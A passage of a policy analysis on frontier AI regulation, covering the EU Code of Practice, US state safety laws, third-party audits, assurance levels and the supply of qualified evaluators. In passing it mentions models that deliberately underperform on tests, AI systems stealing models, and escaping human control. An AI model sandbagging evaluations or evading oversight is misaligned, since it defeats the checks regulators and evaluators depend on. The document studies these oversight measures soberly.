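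The court upheld the open wording, partly because rigid rules could have held back safety as knowledge grew. But it warned that the constitution may oblige legislators to re-examine a policy when unforeseen developments call it into question (translation from the University of Texas School of Law).

The German version of Article 55 uses *Stand der Technik*, the middle level. This suggests how strict the duty is but doesn't settle it, because EU courts interpret terms in EU law independently of national law. The procedure also differs, since the reactor's operator had to satisfy the authority before building, whereas an AI provider can release a model without a licence and defend its testing later.

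### When a whole industry lags

The leading American case on industry custom is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Radio weather reports would have warned the captains to seek shelter, but neither tug had a working receiver. Only one tug line supplied its crews with radio receivers, so the owners had done no worse than most of their competitors. Judge Learned Hand, writing for a federal appeals court, held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

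An AI developer sued for negligence could not therefore win just by showing that its rivals tested in the same way. However, the radio sets were cheap, reliable and already on sale. The argument that a developer should have tested more than its rivals is weaker if the extra test is an expensive, year-long laboratory trial, and it fails if nobody has invented a suitable test.

Judge Learned Hand could overrule the tug owners' custom in *The T.J. Hooper* because judges decide what reasonable care means in negligence cases. A legislature that writes "industry-consensus best practices" into a duty may take that power away by making the industry's custom the legal standard. A drafter can prevent this by adding one sentence: "Conformity with industry practice is evidence, but not proof, that a developer has met this duty."

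### How the Code of Practice defines the terms

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that providers will often need to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

The glossary of the Code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, distinguishes "best practice" from "state of the art". "Best practice" means whatever providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best way to assess and reduce those risks at a given time. "State of the art" means "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". A signatory therefore can't defend a weak test by showing that its competitors use it too, and a method from a university or a public institute can raise the standard even if no company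 has adopted it.

The definition leaves open when a new method reaches the forefront. For example, a developer that still tested with a low token limit after AISI's findings on such limits could argue that one institute's results do not yet define the state of the art. The AI Office could reply that AISI has published the results and that raising a limit requires money but no new invention.

The Code at least stops signatories from relying on an old test for a model's whole life. They must update their report on the model if better evaluation methods, or new doubts about the old ones, materially undermine their case that its risks are acceptable.

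### What the Code asks of an evaluation

Signatories to the Code run lighter checks throughout a model's development and a full assessment before they put it on the market. The full assessment must include state-of-the-art evaluations and open-ended testing for behaviour that nobody predicted. The Code mentions benchmarks, adversarial testing and trials with people as possible methods but doesn't name a particular benchmark.

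Its rules on *rigour* address many of the faults found in public benchmarks. An evaluation must have internal validity, meaning its result is accurate under the test conditions. A provider can show this with large enough samples, repeated runs and measures to keep test questions out of the training data. The evaluation must also have external validity, meaning the result is a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test, and other researchers must be able to reproduce the result. An expert-level score on a written virology exam could have internal validity but lack external validity, as the trial with novices suggests.

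For *elicitation*, testers have to match the skills of the attackers in the provider's risk scenarios and the tools the model will have in ordinary use. They must also minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares these requirements with the reported practice of eight developers. It records practices such as flexible token limits in hacking tests and, in some weapons tests, counting a task as solved if one of five attempts succeeds. Such reports let outsiders see which techniques are already in use, although developers can have good reasons not to publish all their methods.

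The team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Members can show this by having a doctorate or equivalent experience, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or having three years of relevant work experience. Testers also need adequate computing power and access to the model, including, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods.

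Signatories send the *documentation* to the AI Office in a report on each model. The report must contain all results relevant to understanding the risks, explain how testers ran and scored each evaluation and elicited the model's capabilities, and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples. Signatories must also record why they chose a particular best-practice or state-of-the-art method, and provide that record on request.

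The AI Office can check compliance with these rules without first deciding what the state of the art is. For example, an official can see from the documents that nobody on a biology team has studied biology, or that the team finished in only three days. But the Code uses "adequate" and "appropriate" so often that a determined provider could still dispute much of what it requires.

Benchmark scores have a direct effect in one part of the Code. A provider can skip some duties, including external evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model can be one that has already passed a full assessment, or one that was on the market before the Code, if there is no other reason to consider its risks unacceptable. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on up-to-date, inexpensive benchmarks of general and dangerous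 capabilities. The Code also requires a safety margin for measurement error, and the provider must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. Because the provider chooses the benchmarks and benefits from low scores, the AI Office has good reason to check how hard it tried to elicit the new model's abilities.

### Who is writing the technical standards

A management standard covers who in a company is responsible, which records to keep and when to review them, while a test method sets out what to do with a model and how to score the result. A company can be certified to a management standard and still use a worthless test, because the auditor checks only that the company chose, ran and recorded a test according to its own procedures.

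Five bodies produce most of the documents that a drafter might cite:

| Body | Who takes part | Relevant output | Management or testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the European standards bodies' joint committee on AI | Experts sent by national standards bodies, many of them from companies | Standards for high-risk systems, including a draft on quality management, prEN 18286 | Mostly management and system requirements; no harmonised standard for general-purpose models |
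| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, its international counterpart | National standards bodies from around the world | ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI; ISO/IEC TS 4213 on measuring how well models classify things | Mostly management; TS 4213 is a test method, but not for dangerous capabilities |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST | Government staff, with voluntary cooperation from developers | A January 2026 draft on running automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2; its own tests of models | Testing, as voluntary guidance |
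| Frontier Model Forum | Large developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Reports on how its members assess and reduce risks | Descriptions of practice, not standards |
| MLCommons, a non-profit consortium | Companies and academics | AILuminate, a benchmark of 24,000 prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard | Testing, but of responses to harmful requests rather than of capability |

None of these documents is an agreed test of whether a general-purpose model can help someone build a weapon or can escape human control, and neither is NIST's older AI Risk Management Framework. The framework calls for documented test sets, metrics and tools, but El Filali and Bedar point out that it does not define what would be sufficient. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that technical standards for evaluating frontier capabilities do not exist. As a result, assessors design their studies differently,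 which makes their results difficult to compare.

The lack of standards is a problem for Article 55, which refers to "standardised protocols" as well as the state of the art. A provider might argue that it can't breach a duty to use protocols that nobody has standardised. That reading would leave the duty without effect until the standards are ready, so a court would more likely hold that providers must use the best methods available in the meantime.

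CAISI's draft may be the most useful model for legislators because it covers how to choose, run and report a benchmark without depending on a particular set of questions. Instructions to report the token limit, the number of attempts and the margin of error would still make sense after today's questions became too easy. An agency could require this reporting now and add specific tests later. However, the reporting requirements would not prevent a developer from carefully running and reporting an irrelevant test.

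### One poor test under five sets of rules

A hypothetical case illustrates how much the different wordings would matter in a dispute. A developer tests whether its new model can help with biological weapons. Two software engineers give the model one written exam, with a low token limit and one attempt per question. They finish in three days without consulting a biologist. In its published framework, the developer promises "rigorous testing informed by industry best practices".

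| Rules | What the enforcer would have to prove | Strength of the case |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, developer signed the Code | The testing did not reflect the state of the art; the Code's rules on skills, time and elicitation help to show this | Strong |
| AI Act, developer did not sign | The same, but the developer can argue for a different way of complying | Fairly strong, with a longer dispute between experts |
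| California SB 53 | The developer left out a required description, broke its own framework or made a misleading statement | Weak |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, with an auditor's report available from 2028 | Weak, but with better evidence |
| FRONTIER Act bill, as introduced | Which methods are "widely-accepted", and that the developer's approach fell short of the duty attached to them | Weak while the field agrees on so little |

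California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but would have trouble finding a violation here. Because SB 53 only requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" standards and best practices, a truthful statement that it had reviewed them and adopted none might be enough. The attorney general would have a stronger case over the promise of "rigorous" testing, since the developer must comply with its own framework, but the developer would reply that an exam is a rigorous method.

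If the framework instead promised that a virologist would review every biological test, the attorney general needs only to show that this did not happen, which requires no expert evidence about the state of the field. The Californian law is therefore easiest to enforce against developers that make precise promises, so a cautious lawyer would advise a client to make vague ones. Public criticism and customers' expectations encourage developers to be precise, but may not outweigh this legal incentive.

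In Illinois, the yearly audit makes a broken promise more likely to be discovered, but it does not make a vague promise precise. An auditor who thought three days was too short would still have to connect that opinion to something in the framework or the statute.

The FRONTIER Act bill's phrase "widely-accepted" resembles the lowest German level. A federal enforcer would have to show that a method had general support, so a much better test that only one laboratory used would not count. The licensed assessor's judgement and the bill's separate requirement that benefits outweigh catastrophic risk would probably matter more for the largest developers.

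### Companies that write their own yardstick

Critics of general clauses object that regulated companies end up setting the practice by which regulators judge them. The Code's definition of best practice supports this concern because it depends on what providers accept. Relying on an "industry consensus" can also let a slow company block a new method by refusing to accept it and then arguing that no consensus exists. Even the company with the best test has a reason to keep it private if publishing it would oblige the company to run an expensive procedure on every future model.

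The drafting of the Code offers some evidence of industry influence. An earlier draft included expectations about the percentage of engineering hours that providers would commit. Industry commenters called this too prescriptive, and the final text calls for "adequate" staffing and engineering budgets. Lobbying may not have caused the change, since hours are a poor measure of a test's quality. Legislators who had negotiated the AI Act also protested during the drafting that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become voluntary. In the final version, providers must always assess four specified risks, and they consider fundamental rights, among other matters, when identifying further risks.

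Defenders of the process reply that independent experts, not companies, wrote the Code. The Commission appointed the chairs and vice-chairs, who included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. They wrote several drafts over nine months, with comments from providers, civil society and other experts. The wider process had nearly 1,000 participants. The chairs also placed "state of the art" above what providers accept among themselves, which answers much of the objection, at least in principle.

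The chairs' independence protected the text of the Code, but it can't protect later interpretation in the same way. In a statement published with the Code, the chairs recommended a regular review, for example every two years, and continuous guidance from the AI Office. Between reviews, the meaning of "state of the art" depends mainly on what providers do and what the AI Office can challenge. The chairs supported expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that the AI safety team had 38 people at the end of July, and that the Commission had proposed 38 more posts for the whole office, subject to the 2027 budget.

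The companies' other defence is that only they have the necessary knowledge. This is largely true of unreleased models and of how safeguards work inside a product, but much less true of test methods. A government institute produced the findings on token limits, and outside researchers ran the trial with novices, though with some industry funding. Regulators need information and criticism from developers, but they need not let developers decide which methods are good enough.

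German practice suggests how to use industry knowledge without relying on industry alone. DVGW describes official committees that bring together members from public authorities, accident insurers, inspection bodies, science and industry to write technical rules. Their task is to set a high level of safety, with economic considerations secondary. Critics complain that these committees are less open than private standards bodies, especially because the public cannot formally object to drafts. DVGW writes private standards itself, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the point about objections is sound.

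A similar committee for AI evaluation could publish draft methods, answer objections and keep only the test questions secret. This would take longer than letting each developer choose. To limit the delay, a legislature could require developers to record their reasons when they decide not to use a new method that a public institute recommends. The Code already calls for signatories to justify the methods they choose, but a record of why they rejected a recommended method would make it easier to tell a considered decision from one made for convenience. Developers could reasonably ask that the rule apply only to recommendations published before testing began.

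### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office's first requests for information give some indication of how it interprets these duties. Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that is probably too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August.

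One group of requests dealt with safety and the other with copyright and training data. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received the safety questions and about 20 companies received the copyright and training data questions. She confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) puts the total at more than 30, while Mondaq gives that figure for the copyright group alone.

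The safety questions covered protection against theft of a model, including theft by other AI systems, and monitoring after release. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), they also covered what access providers give to external evaluators and what providers do about the evaluators' safety recommendations. Virkkunen added that the Commission had sent the companies guidance on carrying out external evaluations. The Act allows internal testing, so the AI Office seems to be using the Code to interpret Article 55. A provider could still defend a purely internal evaluation, though, because the questions are not a legal ruling.

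Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, similarly concludes that the office expects companies that stayed outside the Code to comply with its three chapters in another way. This matters for Meta, which has not signed, and for xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. A code can thus become the normal measure of compliance while remaining voluntary, because a company that rejects it has to explain what it does instead.

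Published accounts of the requests do not mention a required benchmark or score. The AI Office appears to be starting with procedures and documents. Its staff can compare these across companies before deciding whose testing to examine more closely. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate a model itself. According to Mondaq, a provider that ignores a request or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

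Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the first months of enforcement will decide whether providers treat the Code as a serious framework or a voluntary gesture. Much of that enforcement may happen in private. The AI Act Service Desk calls technical compliance dialogues with providers the office's "first tool of choice", and Virkkunen said that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

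Private talks let a developer discuss dangerous test results frankly, and they can improve its methods faster than a lawsuit would. But other providers, independent evaluators and courts then do not know which methods the office now accepts as state of the art. The office could publish anonymised decisions on the methods it has accepted or rejected, leaving out details that would help an attacker. However, with only about 10 companies in the safety group, readers might often be able to guess which developer a decision was about.

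## Deciding what outside assessors must assess

An outside assessor could examine some of what the AI Office now discusses with developers in private. A legislature that wants such an assessor has to specify what to assess, because "audit" can mean different things. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for both checking a developer's safety claims and judging its systems and practices against standards. In Illinois, the audit is much narrower, covering compliance with one section of a statute.

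### Testing, compliance and adequacy

An outsider can test the model, check whether the developer followed its own framework, or judge whether that framework is good enough.

| Task | Evidence needed | Yardstick | Skills | What a clean result does not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | The model itself, including versions without safeguards, and computing power to test it thoroughly | A level of dangerous capability, or a failure rate for safeguards | Evaluation engineering and knowledge of the danger, such as virology or hacking | That the model lacks abilities the testers failed to elicit, or that the company's other models are safe |
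| Checking compliance | The framework, test records, release approvals, interviews with staff | What the developer promised and what the statute requires | Auditing, with enough technical knowledge to understand the records | That the promises were any good |
| Judging adequacy | All of the above, plus threat scenarios, past incidents and methods that other developers use | A level of risk that somebody has declared acceptable | Risk analysis, technical knowledge and judgement about public policy | That the developer will follow the framework, or that another assessor would agree |

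Schwab's *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* divides the testing further. Outside assessors can repeat the developer's capability evaluations, to see whether it reported only the favourable ones, or they can try to get past the safeguards. A drafter should say which the law requires, because each needs a different version of the model. The public version may refuse dangerous requests and so hide what the model can do, but a version without safeguards can't be used to test them.

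Even a good test can mislead people about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error". Testers might clear a public chatbot while the company's engineers use a stronger model with fewer restrictions. The company might loosen a filter after the test. Thieves might copy the model from poorly protected training computers and run it without safeguards. A compliance auditor with access to internal records is more likely to notice such problems, at least where the framework covers them. The state laws require the framework to cover internal use and the security of unreleased models.

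Adequacy is the hardest of the three to assess. Schwab considers it arguably the most important, but accepts that no authoritative standard for it exists yet.

### What each law or bill requires

| Text | Do outsiders test the model? | Do outsiders check compliance? | Do outsiders judge adequacy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, with exceptions | No | No |
| California SB 53 | Only if the developer chooses; it must disclose their involvement | No | No |
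| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Yes, every year | No, apart from internal controls |
| FRONTIER Act bill, as introduced | Not expressly required, though licensed assessors could do so | Yes, every year, for large developers | Yes, at least every six months, for very large developers |

The Code of Practice is the only one of these texts that clearly commits developers to outside testing. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. The Code leaves it to signatories to review, at least once a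 year, whether their frameworks are still adequate and whether they have followed them.

In California, a developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. It must also summarise, in its report on each new model, how much outside evaluators were involved. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the duty as a "self-described policy commitment" rather than an audit mandate. A developer that truthfully reports no outside involvement has met the reporting duty, unless its framework promised outside tests.

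Law firms disagree about the scope of the Illinois audit. Latham & Watkins and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an audit of compliance with the whole act. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill* describes a check on the developer's framework alone. The final text that the Illinois General Assembly passed has the auditor check compliance with "this Section", which is section 10. That section covers the framework, the reports on new models, the regular summaries of risks from internal use, and the ban on misleading statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections. A developer could therefore fail to report an incident to the state and still get a clean audit, unless the failure also broke its framework.

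The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for better compliance;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the developer has put senior staff in charge and given them real authority;
- the names of the people who worked on the audit;
- the auditor's procedures for conflicts of interest, and any conflicts among those people;
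- the audit's methods and the kind of information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

Only the item on internal controls requires the auditor to judge quality. An auditor could report, for example, that the head of safety has no power to delay a release, even if the developer never promised such a power in its framework. No item requires the auditor to say whether the developer's tests could detect a dangerous capability.

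A developer that fails to get an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. A critical audit report carries no penalty of its own, but the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days and send the redacted copy to the state. The attorney general can also sue over any breach of the framework that the auditor found.

The FRONTIER Act bill would have different assessors check compliance and adequacy. Under the U.S. House text, each large developer would hire an auditor every year to check compliance with its framework. This audit is narrower than the Illinois one because it leaves out the reports on new models. A very large developer would also retain an IVO to judge whether its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, including for models that only its own staff use.

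The developer would have 14 days to respond to the IVO's recommended corrections, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether the response was good enough. If new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to report this within seven days. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have at most 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend development or use of the model. In less urgent cases, the bill would penalise a developer for not responding to a recommendation, but it has no specific penalty for a developer that responds and then does nothing. Later regulations might add one.

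The bill also does not expressly require the IVO to test any models. It would give the IVO access to the developer's systems, and licence applicants must propose benchmarks, so a good IVO would probably run tests. But if the licensing office approved a plan that relied on the developer's own results, no outsider would have to test the model.

The Illinois act accepts a federal law as a substitute only if that law requires audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting. The bill's compliance audit covers incident reporting only as far as the developer's framework does, so it might not qualify. Illinois would then require a broader audit in a federal law than in its own.

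### The audit clauses that legislators dropped

California considered requiring audits before Illinois did. In 2024, its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The auditor would have checked compliance with the developer's own promises and with other duties in the same section. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. To check compliance with those duties, an auditor would have had to decide what was reasonable, which is close to judging adequacy.

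California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected mainly that the bill targeted large, expensive models regardless of how people used them, and he did not specifically object to its audit clause. The state's AI policy working group later recommended third-party audits, according to MultiState, but the final version of SB 53 did not include them.

Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, wanted an outsider to review each developer's safety plan. The bill as introduced would have required large developers to hire auditors and send yearly reports to the attorney general. The definitions in the New York State Senate's copy refer to redactions in an "audit report". According to MultiState, legislators removed the audit requirement before the governor negotiated her own changes to the bill.

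Some published accounts still say New York requires an audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists a yearly independent audit among the act's requirements, but carries an update warning that a new bill would change the act significantly. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* also mentions audit obligations.

The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, repeals the earlier article and replaces it with a new one that does not require large developers to hire outside evaluators. A large developer must describe in detail how it uses third parties and summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. New York can penalise missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and breaches of a developer's own framework, but not the lack of an audit. Illinois can penalise all five.

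Some descriptions of the act are outdated in other ways too. In July 2026, Levi and colleagues still described New York's act as having a harm threshold of 100 people and a $100 million test for computing costs, although the amended text has neither. Anyone comparing these laws should check the current statute rather than rely on a summary.

New York's new oversight office may consider additional "reporting or publication requirements". It could perhaps use this power to make developers publish more of what their outside evaluators found. Requiring developers to hire an auditor would be much harder to justify under that wording, especially since legislators had removed the audit requirement from the bill.

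### A weak framework, followed to the letter

Suppose a developer makes three promises about biological weapons in its framework: its staff will give each new model a written biology exam, the company will release the model only if it scores below 80%, and a named executive will sign the decision. The next model scores 71%. Staff file the result, the executive signs, and the company releases the model.

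External evaluators then test a version of the model that does not refuse requests. With search tools and several attempts at each question, it scores 86%. Biologists on the team also find that it corrects mistakes in laboratory plans that a beginner would miss. They get the same help from the public version after an afternoon of rewording their requests. The evaluators report that the model gives substantial help with dangerous work and that its safeguards are weak. They do not report that the developer broke a promise, because it promised only a basic exam.

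The compliance auditor finds the exam record, the score and the executive's signature, all dated before the release, and reports that the developer has substantially complied, with no material deviations. If the executive's bonus depends on releasing models on time, the auditor could criticise that as a weakness in internal controls, but the report would contain no other criticism.

An assessor of adequacy concludes that the framework is not good enough. It relies on one written exam, doesn't cover tools or repeated attempts, and includes no tests of the safeguards and no reason for the 80% threshold. The assessor recommends correcting these flaws. Under the FRONTIER Act bill, an IVO would also have to weigh the model's benefits. One IVO might settle for a few improvements because thousands of medical researchers use the model, while another might want the company to withdraw it until the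 safeguards work.

Suppose a rival promises much more. Before every release, it will run a trial with novices and have outside virologists review the results. It does this for four releases but skips the trial for the fifth because the update is small.

| Task | Weak framework, every promise kept | Demanding framework, one promise broken |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | Substantial help with dangerous work; weak safeguards | Little dangerous help gets past the safeguards |
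| Checking compliance | Substantially complied | Material deviation |
| Judging adequacy | Inadequate | Adequate, if the developer follows it |

In Illinois, only the compliance audit is mandatory. The more careful developer would get the worse report, and the state could seek to penalize it for breaking its promise.

### Whether to require compliance audits now

The main argument for compliance audits is that they do not require an agreed safety test, because an auditor can use records and interviews to confirm that a developer kept a precise promise. Auditors in other industries do similar work. The idea also has broad political support, at least in Illinois, where the bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Freeman Mathis & Gary reports that some industry groups still objected to the audits.

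Compliance audits also make published frameworks more useful. Without them, outsiders don't know whether a company does what its framework says. Once an auditor has confirmed that a developer relies on a single written exam, for example, researchers and journalists can concentrate on whether that is enough.

The main objection to compliance audits is that they reward modest promises. Schwab argues that a developer can satisfy the law with a framework designed to avoid bad findings rather than to reduce risk. A yearly audit strengthens the existing incentive to keep promises vague, because every precise promise gives the auditor another chance to find a breach. Customers may also take a report that finds no breaches as proof that the model is safe.

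Schwab cites three corporate disasters to support the call for outside assessment. Boeing employees certified parts of the 737 MAX, Merck's painkiller Vioxx stayed on sale despite signs of heart risks, and Arthur Andersen audited Enron while working for it as a consultant. These cases are good evidence against letting companies check themselves or hire auditors who depend on them, but not evidence that compliance audits weaken companies' promises. Nobody can measure that effect for AI yet, because the Illinois audits have not begun.

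The state laws limit the effect by making developers publish and justify material changes to their frameworks, so an established company cannot quietly weaken its promises. But a new company can adopt a weak framework from the start, so it never has to justify weakening one.

The incentive exists because the auditor checks the developer against a document that the developer wrote. A legislature can therefore keep the audit and set a minimum standard for the document. The FRONTIER Act bill does this by requiring the Under Secretary for AI Security to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and to review them every year. Some useful requirements would not need agreement on how much risk is acceptable. For example, a regulator could require each developer to test a version of the model that does not refuse requests, record the token limit and explain how it chose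 its thresholds, all of which an auditor could check.

Schwab would have the legislature require adequacy assessments first and let the regulator write the criteria later. This would stop officials from using the lack of a standard as a reason to wait indefinitely. But until the criteria existed, each assessor would apply its own, and a developer could fairly object to being publicly faulted under unpublished rules.

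A more cautious option is for the compliance auditor to list important practices that other large developers have published and the audited developer lacks, without judging whether the developer's practices are adequate. In the example, the auditor would add to the clean report that competitors test their models with tools and without refusals, while this developer does not. An auditor could learn most of this from public frameworks. The list would be less useful if the whole industry lagged, and it might encourage developers to copy one another instead of finding better methods.

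### How much the assessor verifies

Two assessors doing the same task can deserve different amounts of trust, depending on what they were able to check. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this difference. A level describes how confident the auditor can be, not how safe the developer is, so an audit at a high level could still find that a company's safeguards are poor.

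| Level | What the auditor does | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Tests one system for a few weeks, with some internal information, and largely trusts the company's statements | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already achievable |
| AAL-2, moderate | Spends months interviewing staff, repeating some internal evaluations and checking release decisions | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
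| AAL-3, high | Monitors the company for years, with full access to its models and authority to examine anything | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Assumes that the company may be cheating, and uses hardware checks and unannounced inspections | New methods of evasion; compromised hardware suppliers | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

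The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Its cost estimates are very uncertain. Some of its authors also work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have a professional interest in more outside assessment. Still, the costs are small for the companies concerned. A $1 million audit would be about 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just above the Illinois revenue threshold.

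A higher AAL does not change what an auditor must assess. In the example, a compliance auditor at AAL-1 might accept the filed exam score. At AAL-2, the auditor might repeat the exam and discover that staff had left out a run on which the model scored 83%. Neither auditor would have to object to the exam itself unless the law also required them to judge whether it was adequate.

Findings also go out of date at different speeds. A yearly audit may be enough to check who has the authority to stop a release, but a change to a filter can invalidate a test of the safeguards within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want periodic reviews of what changes slowly, further reviews triggered by new releases and serious incidents, and automated monitoring of what changes fastest. Each finding would come with a list of the conditions it depends on and lapse when they no longer hold.

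The Illinois act requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and describe their methods, but it does not set a level of assurance. One auditor could certify substantial compliance after two weeks of reading documents, and another after months of interviews and repeated tests. A drafter could reveal this difference by requiring the lead auditor to state, for each main finding, whether the team verified it or accepted the company's word.

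## Finding out whether enough qualified evaluators exist

Thorough assessments require skilled evaluators, and observers disagree about whether enough exist. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes a robust ecosystem of safety and benchmarking groups. Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI accountability lab at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the ecosystem "not robust enough right now" in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, estimates in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide.

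All three could be right, because none of them specifies how much work these organisations would have to do. A legislature can get a better answer by counting possible assessors by type, estimating the work its law would create, and comparing the two for each kind of assessment.

### Who could do the work

| Type | Examples | Relevant experience | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit testers | METR, Transluce, SecureBio | Testing unreleased models, sometimes from inside the company | Few staff |
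| Commercial testers | Vals AI, EquiStamp, Goodfire | Building benchmarks or studying how models work internally | Many specialise in something other than catastrophic risk |
| Government institutes | AISI, CAISI, the AI Office | Running their own tests and sharing methods | Staff have other duties |
| Accounting and consulting firms | The large accounting firms, Accenture, Capgemini | Checking companies against written controls; staffing large projects | Few specialists in dangerous capabilities |
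| Certification companies and test laboratories | Schellman, UL Solutions, France's LNE | Certifying products and management systems | Little work on catastrophic risk |
| Universities | Individual research groups | New methods; knowledge of subjects such as virology | Hard to assemble a team at short notice |

METR has the best-documented record of the specialist testers. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, according to its website, which lists 27 technical staff. It had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and about 30 in April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. By October it had fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC.

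METR's funding has grown much faster than its staff. CNBC reports that it received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, and that in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. Donors may spread such commitments over several years. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), for example, announced about $17 million from a single initiative, more than METR's total contributions that year. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions strong interest from candidates, so METR is probably short of people with the right experience rather than applicants.

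A single assignment can occupy a large part of such a group. According to Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic examining one claim, that the company's models had not yet doubled the pace of its progress. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* reports that six METR researchers work inside the company under a further arrangement from October. Six people are equal to more than a fifth of the technical staff listed on METR's website. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and pointed out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. His objection applies to an audit of the whole company, but a small team can still investigate a narrow question well.

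In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. METR will run two assessments at OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The two leading American developers are therefore using the same small organisation before any law requires them to.

Commercial testers can grow quickly when investors are interested. Vals AI grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced $40 million in funding, according to CNBC. But it builds benchmarks for industry-specific tasks, which takes different skills from testing whether a model helps someone make a pathogen.

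More staff would not remove every bottleneck, because some test materials are expensive. Chris Canal, chief executive of EquiStamp, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that a harder version of one hacking benchmark would require unpublished software flaws, which can sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each. At those prices, twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of testing.

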